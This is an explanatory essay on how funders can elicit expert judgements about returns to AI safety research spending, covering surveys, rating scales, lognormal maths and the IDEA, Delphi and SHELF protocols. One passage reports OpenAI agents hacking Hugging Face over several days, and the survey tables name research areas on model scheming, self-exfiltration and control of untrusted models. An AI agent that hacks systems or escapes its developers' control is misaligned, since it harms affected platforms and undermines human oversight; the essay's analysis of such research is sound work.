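# Expert elicitation of uncertain returns to AI safety research spending

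## What is being estimated, and why it takes judgement

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting experts' judgements about an uncertain quantity. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a number that the available data are too sparse to settle. This is the case for funding AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to limit the damage when they do not. Philanthropic funders expect to commit well over a billion dollars to the field in 2026, with very little evidence of what earlier funding achieved. To estimate what another million dollars would do for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) or for tests of dangerous capabilities, they have to rely on the judgement of researchers and grantmakers. People disagree about how to ask for that judgement, how far to trust it, and how to turn it into a budget.

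### What a funder would need to know

Suppose a funder has $20 million and five lines of research to choose from. Each line has a return curve, which gives the benefit as a function of total spending by all funders. The funder's money adds to what others have already spent, so the relevant quantity is the marginal return, the extra benefit from the next dollar. This is the slope of the curve at present spending.

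Average returns are a poor guide to this slope. Suppose an older line of research has received $50 million and produced 100 units of benefit, while a younger one has received $5 million and produced 5. The older line has produced twice as much benefit per dollar. But if its best people already have all the money they can use, the next million may add only half a unit there, compared with one and a half units in the younger line.

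Not every curve flattens steadily from the start. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers whether about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable advances in each of 105 areas of technical work. Eight areas came out as highly important but not tractable at that scale. Some were in security engineering, such as supply-chain integrity, and others were attempts at a deep understanding of models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these areas need larger programmes over more years. If they are right, the curve for these areas begins almost flat and steepens later, so a funder who looked only at the slope at present spending would never fund them. For such areas, it is more useful to estimate what a lump sum of, say, $100 million would achieve compared with spending nothing.

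Even when extra spending has high returns, a grant is not worth much if the work would have gone ahead without it. A grant's counterfactual value is the difference it makes compared with what would otherwise have happened. If there is a 70% chance that someone else would have paid in full, the grant buys on average 30% of the project's value, plus the value of whatever the other funder does with the money it saves. The value of that saved money is easy to forget, and it may be most of the grant's value if the other funder also supports safety research.

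The return on safety spending is harder to estimate because AI companies do safety research for their own reasons. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Work on better use of human feedback made up 39% of the papers and mechanistic interpretability 24%, while the search found none on risks from interactions between AI systems. A donor who funded more work on human feedback would have risked duplicating the companies' research. The count is only a rough guide, because it misses unpublished work and is more than two years old.

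The counterfactual should also account for the funder's own staff. In a comment on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, estimates that without one colleague its grants in interpretability and theory would have been fewer and less useful. If so, some of the value credited to the money came from the person who found the project.

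### Units of benefit

So far "benefit" has had no unit, and the choice of one changes what an expert has to know.

The most concrete option is to estimate the chance of reaching a research milestone, such as a method that by 2029 catches deliberate deception in nine out of ten test cases. A specialist can make this estimate, and others can later check it. But it leaves out everything that must happen between a working method and a safer world, starting with whether any developer adopts the method. O'Brien and colleagues therefore asked respondents to rate each area's importance separately, by how strongly they agreed that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage).

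Percentage points of risk reduction are closer to what most safety funders want to buy, but estimating them takes far more judgement. The expert has to assess the chance that the research succeeds, the chance that developers use it, and the size of the danger it addresses. If two researchers agree that a programme would remove a hundredth of the total risk, but one puts that total at 5% and the other at 50%, their estimates will differ tenfold (0.05 and 0.5 percentage points) even though they agree about the research. Nobody can check either figure afterwards, and the unit leaves out any benefit besides lower risk.

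A relative estimate doesn't require agreement on the total risk. An evaluator estimates that grant A is worth, for example, two to five times as much as grant B, and the size of the danger cancels out if both grants address the same one. But the ratio doesn't show whether either grant is worth making. A donor can't use it to decide whether to fund malaria nets instead, or to keep the money until next year, unless the comparison includes something outside safety research. Ratios also don't work when a grant may do harm, since "three times as good as something harmful" has no sensible meaning.

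### Why the record does not settle the matter

A malaria charity can at least count cases before and after its work. The catastrophes that AI safety funders most want to prevent have not happened, and their absence so far is not evidence that any particular grant worked. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions a smaller failure that did happen, in which a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over multiple days. Incidents like this help us judge the danger, but we cannot tell from a single case which of five research lines would have prevented it, or at what cost.

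People dispute whether a line of research has succeeded even when it has plainly produced something. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences among its outputs, began as a safety technique. Delaney and colleagues note that it also makes models more useful to customers, and they see no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research. Someone who believes that better products speed up a dangerous race could count the technique as a loss, while someone who believes that it keeps current systems tolerably well behaved would count it among the field's best returns.

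Funders' own success stories have a different weakness. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), by Manifund, a platform for public charitable grants, describes a $143,000 grant in August 2023 that got the research organisation Timaeus started. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an alignment research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of the programme because giving depends on a few large hits. Those successes are not enough on their own, because the reader would also need to know about the grants that came to nothing and guess whether someone else would have backed Timaeus in 2023. The sign of success here is also a larger grant, which shows that another funder agreed with Manifund's judgement but does not measure any reduction in risk.

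The field also moves faster than evidence can accumulate. Delaney and colleagues found nothing in the company papers up to July 2024 on techniques for containing models that their developers do not trust. Two years later, Coefficient Giving reported that its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for that agenda. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history based on 323 documented events between 2005 and June 2026, describes research directions that appear, merge or fade, with money and research attention often shifting years apart. The track record of one generation of methods may therefore be a poor guide to how well the next will perform.

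### Present spending

Estimating a slope "at present spending" requires knowing how much is currently spent. The fullest recent count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | $1,000M | Its own statement of commitments |
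| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate; no list of grants yet |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | An upper limit for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund based in the UK | No figure | $100M | A plan in a job posting |
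| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed by Jaan Tallinn and, from 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | Mostly recommendations already published |
| Lightcone Commons, a joint grant round begun in 2026 | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | About $15M | $40M | Private communications to Manifund |
| Five smaller funders | About $17M | About $53M | Mixed, partly extrapolation |

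The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The 2025 total also has no entry for Astralis, and several of the 2026 figures are hoped-for amounts.

How spending is defined matters at least as much. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, covering technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting organisations). Manifund's figure for 2025 is $409 million, taken from the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds. Neither figure measures research spending alone. SFF's total also includes other causes, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86%.

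Coefficient's 2026 figure also includes money that will be spent in later years, because it counts multi-year grants such as $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The table excludes most public money and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. In the public sector, the UK's AI Security Institute runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. The institute puts the programme's total support at £27 million, some of it from companies and foundations, and has announced the first 60 awards.

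The rapid growth in spending complicates estimates of marginal returns more than its level does. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in the whole of 2025. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed researchers between December 2024 and March 2025, so the answers about "an additional $10 million" may describe returns at a level of funding the field has since passed. More money may follow. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut, though for causes of every kind. People able to judge proposals are scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, predicts that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30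 million in the first year.

### Two programmes with the same median

An expert who says that a programme is "worth about 3 units" leaves out the most useful part of the judgement, how wrong that estimate might be. A probability distribution expresses this uncertainty by assigning a probability to every range of outcomes. The usual shortcut is to ask the expert for a 90% interval, a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and fit a standard curve to it.

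Suppose the value of programme A has a 90% interval of 1 to 9 units, the value of programme B has one of 0.3 to 30, and both are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. A lognormal quantity is always positive and has a long tail of high values. This shape suits a result that is the product of several uncertain factors, such as the size of an advance and how widely developers use it.

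The median, the value that the programme is as likely to exceed as to miss, is the square root of low × high. For A that is √(1 × 9) = 3, and for B √(0.3 × 30) = 3. The mean, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by probability, takes two steps:

σ = ln(high/low) / 3.29

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Here σ measures spread on the logarithmic scale, and the central 90% of a bell curve is 3.29σ wide. For A, σ is ln(9)/3.29 = 0.67 and the mean is about 3.75. For B, σ is ln(100)/3.29 = 1.40 and the mean is about 8.0.

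The two programmes have the same median return, and each has an even chance of outperforming the other, but B's mean return is more than twice A's. A funder who wants a high chance of at least 1 unit should still choose A, which has a 95% chance of that, compared with 78% for B. A funder who makes many such grants and cares about the total should lean towards B. Delaney and colleagues reason in the same way when they advise funders to be willing to back "moonshots", which will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked.

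However, B's advantage is weakly supported. About 40% of its mean comes from the best 5% of outcomes, those above 30 units, and the expert has said only that these are unlikely. Widening the interval to 0.15 to 60 leaves the median at 3 but raises the mean to nearly 16. An expert could easily hesitate between those two intervals, which is why calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, matters so much for means. The lognormal shape also rules out zero and negative values, which is an uncomfortable assumption in a field where some people think that certain successes did harm.

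### The rival approaches

The methods differ mainly in how much of their judgement experts must put into numbers. Ratings require the least. Many researchers score each area from 1 to 5, and the averages give a ranking. In the most demanding methods, an interviewer follows a fixed set of steps, called a protocol, to obtain full probability distributions from experts, and a portfolio model then divides the budget among the research lines. Analysts have completed this whole process for energy research, but nobody appears to have published more than parts of it for AI safety.

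Direct comparison means estimating how many times better one project is than another, without estimating the absolute value of either. Delegation means having chosen evaluators supply the numbers. SFF (2025) describes a 2025 round in which twelve evaluators stated how much each additional dollar to an applicant would be worth, and the funder decided how far to defer to each evaluator. The round ended with $34.33 million in recommendations.

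Others distrust the numbers. If programme B's estimated value doubles when an expert shifts the ends of an interval by a factor of two, they can fairly ask whether the calculation adds anything to the expert's hunch, and whether a funder would do better to hire people with good judgement and let them choose.

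## The case for short ratings from many experts

A funder who hires good people and lets them choose what to fund still depends on what those people know, and AI safety has become too broad for anyone to know all of it. A specialist in interpretability may have no idea whether another $10 million would do much to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. Surveys address this by asking each researcher to rate only the areas they know, and an analyst then combines the ratings.

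Surveys also take little of each expert's time. O'Brien and colleagues, who ran theirs for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told researchers to expect about ten minutes for each group of related areas they chose to rate. The average respondent rated about ten areas, or about two groups, so the 53 respondents spent roughly 18 hours in total. A researcher who would never give a funder a day of interviews may well give twenty minutes, so an analyst can ask hundreds of people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of 272 experts, about five times as many as the IAPS survey. Its questions were about risks rather than research, but it shows that a panel of that size is possible.

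The main alternative to short ratings for covering a whole field is a consensus document. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) drew on several rounds of written and in-person comments from dozens of researchers to set out what they broadly agree on. This helps a funder identify research directions worth considering, but it helps less with choosing among them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition, like other overviews of the field, did not rank research directions. Ratings at least give an order, and they record who disagreed and by how much.

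### An early attempt, in 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and similar organisations, and 44 answered. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The comparison was with a world as similar as possible to ours but with a huge effort on safety, for example ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years. The mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%. He also asked how likely it was that the same loss would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer to that question was about 40% and the median 30%.

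Even a two-question survey can correct an insider's impression of what experts believe. Bensinger, who had been talking to safety researchers for years, had claimed that at least 80% of those at five leading organisations would put the chance of such a loss from unsolved technical problems above 10%. In his survey, 19 respondents named one of those organisations and did technical or strategy research, and only 11 of them gave a figure above 10% for his question about too little research. If his 80% had been right and the respondents had been typical, a count of 11 or fewer would have occurred by chance about one time in forty. He thought that opinion might have shifted since he formed the estimate in 2017, but conceded that he should have hedged it more.

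The answers are much less useful as a guide to spending, because they estimate the total gain still available to the entire field from an enormous increase in effort. A respondent who answers 20% may think the next $10 million would achieve a thousandth of that gain, or a millionth. The answers also ranged from about 2% to 98%, partly because people read the question differently. One respondent would have changed their answer considerably if "research" had included work done while building the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can). Another was unsure whether to count cases in which the research existed but developers failed to apply it.

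The form of the question may have mattered too. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke and colleagues (2021) had polled 135 researchers the previous August and received 75 responses. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. This was a third of the median for Bensinger's question about AI systems defying their deployers' intentions, even though Clarke's question also covered deliberate misuse. MIRI staff, who gave the highest estimates, made up a larger share of Bensinger's respondents, which explains some of the difference. But Clarke and colleagues had also offered a menu of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, and Bensinger suspected that such a menu makes low answers look normal.

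### 105 areas and 53 respondents

O'Brien and colleagues asked directly about money. They compiled their list of areas from the literature and talks with about 15 experts, then invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written papers that exemplify each area. Of these, 53 rated at least one area, a response rate of about 10%.

Each respondent picked one or more of 20 categories. For every area in those categories, they marked their agreement with the two statements given earlier, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). One was about the area's importance and the other about its tractability, meaning what $10 million over two years would achieve. Respondents could skip an area or answer "I don't know". Each area's "promise" score is its mean importance rating multiplied by its mean tractability rating, with a maximum of 25. The analysis left out 29 areas that had two or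 fewer ratings on either statement.

These are the 15 areas they list as most promising, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
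| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Measures and tests for groups of agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Security of multi-agent systems | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Estimating cyber threats from advanced models | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
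| Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
| Safety of interactions between agents | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
| How language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |
| Control of models that developers do not trust | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |

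The stated rule was a mean of at least 4 on both statements. Two of the 15 areas, interactions between agents and how models reason, don't meet it. Under the rule, they would be replaced by two lower-scoring areas, one on transparency and communication protocols and the other on aligning AI with a plurality of values.

Most of the areas rated important but hard to advance with $10 million are in security. Access control has the widest gap, with 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. The other security areas are supply-chain integrity (4.57 and 3.00); preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems (4.00 and 2.75); protecting weights and encryption keys (4.50 and 3.25); confidential computing, which runs models inside protected hardware (4.57 and 3.43); and detecting tampered models or poisoned data (4.00 and 3.00). Three more areas concern understanding and training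 models: the study of how models reason, which appears on both lists; eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows (4.25 and 3.25); and iterated distillation and amplification, in which weaker AI systems help to train stronger ones (4.00 and 3.22). That makes nine areas, though the paper's summary gives the number as eight.

Small changes in the answers would have reordered the top of the table. If one of the three people who rated the importance of forecasting new abilities had chosen "agree" instead of "strongly agree", forecasting would have ranked third. If one rater had also scored its tractability a point lower, it would have ranked fifth.

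The ranking also rests on fewer independent judgements than 53 respondents and 546 ratings suggest, because people rated whole categories at a time. The three kinds of test in the top five belong to one category, and their high positions probably come from the same three or four people. All the multi-agent areas ranked in the top 30, which the authors take as a sign of growing concern, but only about seven people rated them, and those people had chosen the category themselves. Since most respondents covered only a couple of categories, comparing, say, security with interpretability largely means comparing two sets of raters who may use the scale differently.

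The rank of the work on hidden abilities is better supported, because 16 raters scored it and largely agreed. The sampling error on its two means is about 0.3 points either way. Every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy went unranked because too few experts rated it, as did tests of whether AI can automate AI research. For a funder, the value of these areas is unknown, and a missing rank does not mean a low score.

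### Asking leaders what deserves more

A survey in February 2026 covered all work to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees beforehand, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. One question was whether "the community tackling x-risks" should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks and fields. The scale ran from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2).

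The clearest result was for takeover by people using AI, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Its mean rating was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more spent on the problem. Work on making the future better, beyond ensuring survival, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, the concern behind much technical safety research, averaged −0.14, but respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for it, while those who expected AGI later leaned towards fewer.

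The organisers also asked respondents to pick up to three of 14 sub-fields as "most important to direct significantly more resources to". Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US led the list. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 people who answered.

Respondents may not have been answering the same question, so this result does not necessarily mean that another million dollars for technical research would achieve little. Some may have assumed a fixed total budget, in which more for one field means less for another, while others may have assumed a budget that could grow, in which case they could consistently ask for more for every field. The question also did not distinguish between fields that use money well and fields that have too little of it, and a mean of −0.14 cannot be converted into a percentage of a budget.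 The same respondents' estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, so even those who chose the same answer may have had very different benefits in mind.

Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) sought even faster answers in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, asking readers to spend less than five minutes on a whole set of polls. Some polls were about where the next dollar is best spent, for example on research into AI suffering or AI consciousness. One reader objected that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions, and that he did not trust forecasts made in minutes about such hard questions. Woodward agreed that there might be a trade-off between clarity and accessibility. Clarity seems more valuable to a funder, because another hundred answers don't help much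 if the respondents understood the question differently.

### From ratings to returns

Even when the question is clear, the IAPS promise score differs from the return because it relies on agreement ratings, which mix the size of the benefit with the rater's confidence in it. A researcher who is certain that an area would bring a modest but significant reduction in risk will strongly agree that it is important. Another who sees a 50% chance that an area would remove nearly all the risk and a 50% chance that it would have no effect may well tick "neutral", although its average benefit is far larger.

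The answers are also ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. "Strongly agree" is above "agree", but nobody knows by how much, and multiplying the scores requires knowing those distances. Suppose area X has 4 for importance and 5 for tractability, and area Y has 5 and 4, so both score 20. The survey doesn't rule out that "agree" on importance stands for removing 1% of the total risk and "strongly agree" for removing 10%, while on tractability they stand for a 60% and an 80% chance of success. In that case, X is worth 0.8 × 1% = 0.8% of the risk and Y is worth 0.6 × 10% = 6%, seven and a half times as much.

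Numbering the five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would have dropped access control from 44th place to 48th, even with identical responses.

Access control and work on building AI systems whose safety developers can verify mathematically both scored 13.06. Four people rated access control, and all of them thought it important. Twelve people rated verifiable systems and disagreed more than about any other ranked area, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 for tractability on a scale four points wide. Despite the equal scores, a funder might reasonably plan a larger programme for access control but want to know why raters were split on verifiable systems before doing the same there.

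More elaborate formulas help somewhat. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), 14 workshop participants scored the importance of areas in AI security, and seven other experts judged how difficult each would be to implement. The resulting cost-effectiveness score also accounts for how much others already address the area, so it is closer to a marginal return than the promise score is. But it still starts from an average importance rating, so a score twice as high does not mean twice the benefit per dollar.

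Another limitation is that $10 million is a single point on the return curve. One area might get all its benefit from the first $2 million, while another might produce nothing until $8 million had been spent. Raters could tick the same box for both. Giving $10 million to each of the top 15 areas would cost $150 million, less than half of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. A funder spending that much needs to know what the second and third $10 million would do in each area.

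Finally, a rating doesn't show how sure the expert is. Programmes A and B from the earlier example, with the same median and very different means, could easily get the same rating. The spread between raters doesn't show this either, because four people can all tick "agree" while each is guessing. Near the top of the scale, the spread is also partly an artefact of the scale, since four ratings can average 4.75 only if three are 5 and one is 4.

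### What the authors claim

O'Brien and colleagues present their survey as the first to quantify expert judgement across such a comprehensive list. They call the results directional and ask readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many. The survey is useful in this way for drawing up a shortlist. The theory of how neural networks train came last, with a score of 4.67, and is unlikely to belong above the monitoring of agents, even with only three raters.

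O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders put money within two years into tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check) and multi-agent work, which they describe as areas with strong consensus and too little capital. The tests have the best support, especially the work on hidden abilities. The case for scalable oversight is weaker. Monitoring of agents came fourth, but the five techniques that the survey lists under scalable oversight came between 32nd and 69th. The ratings do not show whether these areas have too little capital, because the questions did not cover current spending. Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on dangerous capabilities, O'Brien and colleagues cite five who wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main bottleneck.

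The authors are also encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This is less encouraging because the respondents picked the categories themselves, usually their own fields. The authors acknowledge that they could not check for bias towards a respondent's own work, because the survey was anonymous, and suggest asking about specialities next time.

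The call for larger programmes on the hard security problems may well be right, but respondents rated only a $10 million investment. A low rating at that amount is equally consistent with an area that needs $50 million and one where no amount of money would help.

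## The case for structured protocols that yield probability distributions

Survey designers can distinguish those two cases by asking about $50 million as well as $10 million. Decision analysts, who use probability to help organisations choose under uncertainty, ask such questions and want each answer as a range with a probability attached.

Proponents of structured protocols argue that funders rely on probability estimates whether or not anyone writes them down. A funder who gives $10 million to agent monitoring and nothing to access control has assumed something about what the money would do in each. Once the assumption is written down, other people can dispute it, and the funder can later compare it with what happened. Vague words make this difficult. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecast of "significant" harm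 is much harder to prove wrong than a forecast of a tenfold rise.

A distribution can also go straight into a portfolio model, which a rating cannot.

### Errors that careful questions can reduce

People make predictable mistakes when they estimate uncertain quantities. Their estimates move towards the first number they hear, an effect called anchoring. If a form mentions that last year's panel gave a programme a 20% chance of success, this year's answers will probably cluster around 20%. Most people are also overconfident, so the truth falls outside their 90% intervals much more often than one time in ten. In a meeting, the most senior or most talkative person can pull everyone else's estimates towards their own. This influence may be stronger than usual in AI safety, where one philanthropic funder supplies most of the money and junior researchers may not want to contradict its advisers.

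A protocol is meant to limit these errors through the wording and order of the questions, and through rules about who sees whose answers. *Expert Status and Performance* describes one such procedure, designed to counter anchoring, overconfidence and dominant individuals. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* argues that scientists must use a structured protocol whenever their work depends on expert judgement. Few do so in conservation, the guide's field, and it suggests that lack of money and time may be why.

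### The four steps of IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Suppose a funder wants to know how many units of benefit a programme would yield.

In the first step, each expert reads the same definitions and background evidence, then answers alone. The question has four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
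4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first makes experts think about how the programme might fail or succeed before they settle on a number. Someone who has already given a best guess tends to place the bounds too close to it. The fourth part lets experts choose their own level of confidence. Many people struggle to produce a 90% interval on request but can give a range that feels natural and then judge how much they trust it.

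The second step is a discussion. The organiser shows the group everyone's answers and reasons, usually without names, and a facilitator asks about the differences. One expert may know of a failed experiment that the others haven't heard of, or two may discover that they meant different things by "success". The group doesn't try to agree. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues in biotechnology, the participants sought only a shared understanding of the terms, and their scores stayed anonymous in both rounds.

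Each expert then answers the four-part question again, alone, and may revise or keep any of their first answers. Finally, the analyst combines the second answers, usually by taking a plain average. Some analysts give more weight to experts who did well on test questions, and people disagree about how to pool answers that are far apart.

Experts can do most of this remotely. According to *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, the four-part question can draw numbers from experts who would otherwise avoid giving any, and the discussion sometimes reveals rival explanations that deserve further study. Finding those explanations is useful even if the numbers are poor.

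The nearest evidence on judging research comes from *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, which reports that IDEA helped groups predict accurately which published findings would replicate. Its authors helped develop the protocol, so they have an interest in the result. Predicting replication is also easier than predicting the returns on research that nobody has done yet, because the study already exists and the answer is yes or no and arrives soon.

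### From 70% confidence to 90%

Different experts will give intervals at different levels of confidence, so the analyst has to put them on a common footing. The usual method stretches each side of the interval in proportion:

new low = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 90 / confidence

new high = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 90 / confidence

Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 1.5 units, a highest of 8 and a best guess of 3, and is 70% confident that the range contains the true value. Stretching the range to 90% confidence multiplies each bound's distance from the best guess by 90/70, or about 1.29. The new low is 3 − 1.5 × 1.29 ≈ 1.1, and the new high is 3 + 5 × 1.29 ≈ 9.4.

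This is simple, but it assumes that each extra percentage point of confidence widens the interval by the same amount. Most distributions thin out towards the ends, so the last few points widen it more. On a bell curve, going from 70% to 90% widens the interval by a factor of 1.59. Applying that factor to the logarithms of the values, as suits the lognormal curve used earlier, gives an interval of 1.0 to 14.2. A lognormal fitted to the first interval has a mean of about 4.0 units, and one fitted to the second has a mean of about 5.2. The programme's estimated value therefore rises by almost a third, although the expert's answers haven't changed.

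Proportional stretching can also produce impossible values. An expert who gives a low of 1, a high of 8 and a best guess of 3 with only 50% confidence gets a new low of −0.6, even if the benefit cannot be negative. The analyst can cut the interval off at zero, but it is better to go back and ask the expert about very bad outcomes.

Asking for a "best guess" causes a larger problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that experts tend to report the mode, the single most likely value. For a symmetrical distribution, the mode equals the median and the mean. For programme B from the earlier example, the median is 3 and the mean is 8, but the mode is only about 0.4. An expert with exactly that distribution in mind could honestly answer "0.4", and an analyst who took this for a mean would undervalue the programme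 by a factor of 20.

Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as the mode and fit a distribution to it and the interval. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as financial damage they use a PERT distribution, a relative of the beta with a minimum *a*, a mode *m*, a maximum *b* and a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. The fixed maximum prevents absurd values, but it also assigns less probability to the rare, enormous success that may account for much of a research programme's value. They accept that their method probably understates extreme outcomes and recommend modelling these separately.

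### Delphi and the Sheffield framework

IDEA is a modified form of Delphi, an older method in which experts fill in questionnaires over several rounds. Between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, but in the classical version they never talk to one another. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review, names reduced social pressure as one of the method's main strengths compared with other group methods. But a written summary may not reveal that two experts have read the question differently. Many Delphi studies also continue until the answers converge, and experts may move towards the middle because they are tired of being outliers.

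The Sheffield framework, known as SHELF, relies much more on conversation. Experts first write down their own judgements, and then a facilitator helps them agree on one distribution. They can keep their own opinions while they try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* distinguishes such behavioural combination, in which the group combines its own judgements, from combination by a formula.

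SHELF produces a single agreed distribution, which is convenient for a portfolio model. It also lets the group weigh a strong argument that only one member has made, which would have little effect on an average of nine answers. But an AI safety funder usually wants to see the disagreement too. If half a panel gives a programme a 5% chance of success and the other half gives it 60%, the funder may want to pay for an experiment that would show which half is right. An agreed distribution centred on 30% could hide that split, whereas IDEA preserves the individual answers.

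### How two studies of AI risk used IDEA

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, used IDEA in two studies published in 2025. In the pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a cybercrime group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. They described the model's ability by naming the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and told the experts to assume a 25% chance of success without a model. The larger study covered a whole ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, from the number of criminal groups to the cost of recovery.

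| | Pilot | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Experts invited | 20 | 43 |
| Experts who took part | 7 answered everything; the analysis left out 2 | 9 |
| Estimates per expert in each round | 5 | 50 |
| Form of each estimate | One probability | The four-part question |
| Rounds | 2 | 2 |
| Format | A two-hour online workshop | Answers in the experts' own time, with an online workshop between rounds |

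The experts in both studies estimated how much more harm criminals could do with better AI. Nobody asked them how far $10 million of safety research would reduce that extra harm, so neither study measured returns to research. Murray and colleagues also advise against basing decisions on the larger study's exact figures yet. Even so, the two studies show how the protocol works on questions about AI with little data.

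In the pilot, experts had seven and a half minutes to read about a task and answer, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half to revise. The published answers contain 29 pairs of first and second estimates. The median change was one percentage point, and ten estimates did not change. The largest change was from 75% to 30%, which brought that expert's estimate closer to the others' estimates and may have corrected a misreading.

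These small movements understate the influence of discussion, because the experts gave their first answer to each new task after talking about the previous one. They had split into two groups, and on the easiest task nearly all the first answers lay between 25% and 35%. By the hardest task, the first answers were 65% to 75% in one group but 37% and 38% in the other. The first group had come to see the harder exercises as close to real malware development, while the second had decided that real attacks are much messier than any exercise. The final averages were about 72% and 38%, so an organiser who had convened only one group would have reported one of these figures with no sign of the other. With so few people, the groups may have differed from the start, but a funder would be wise to run at least two groups on any important question.

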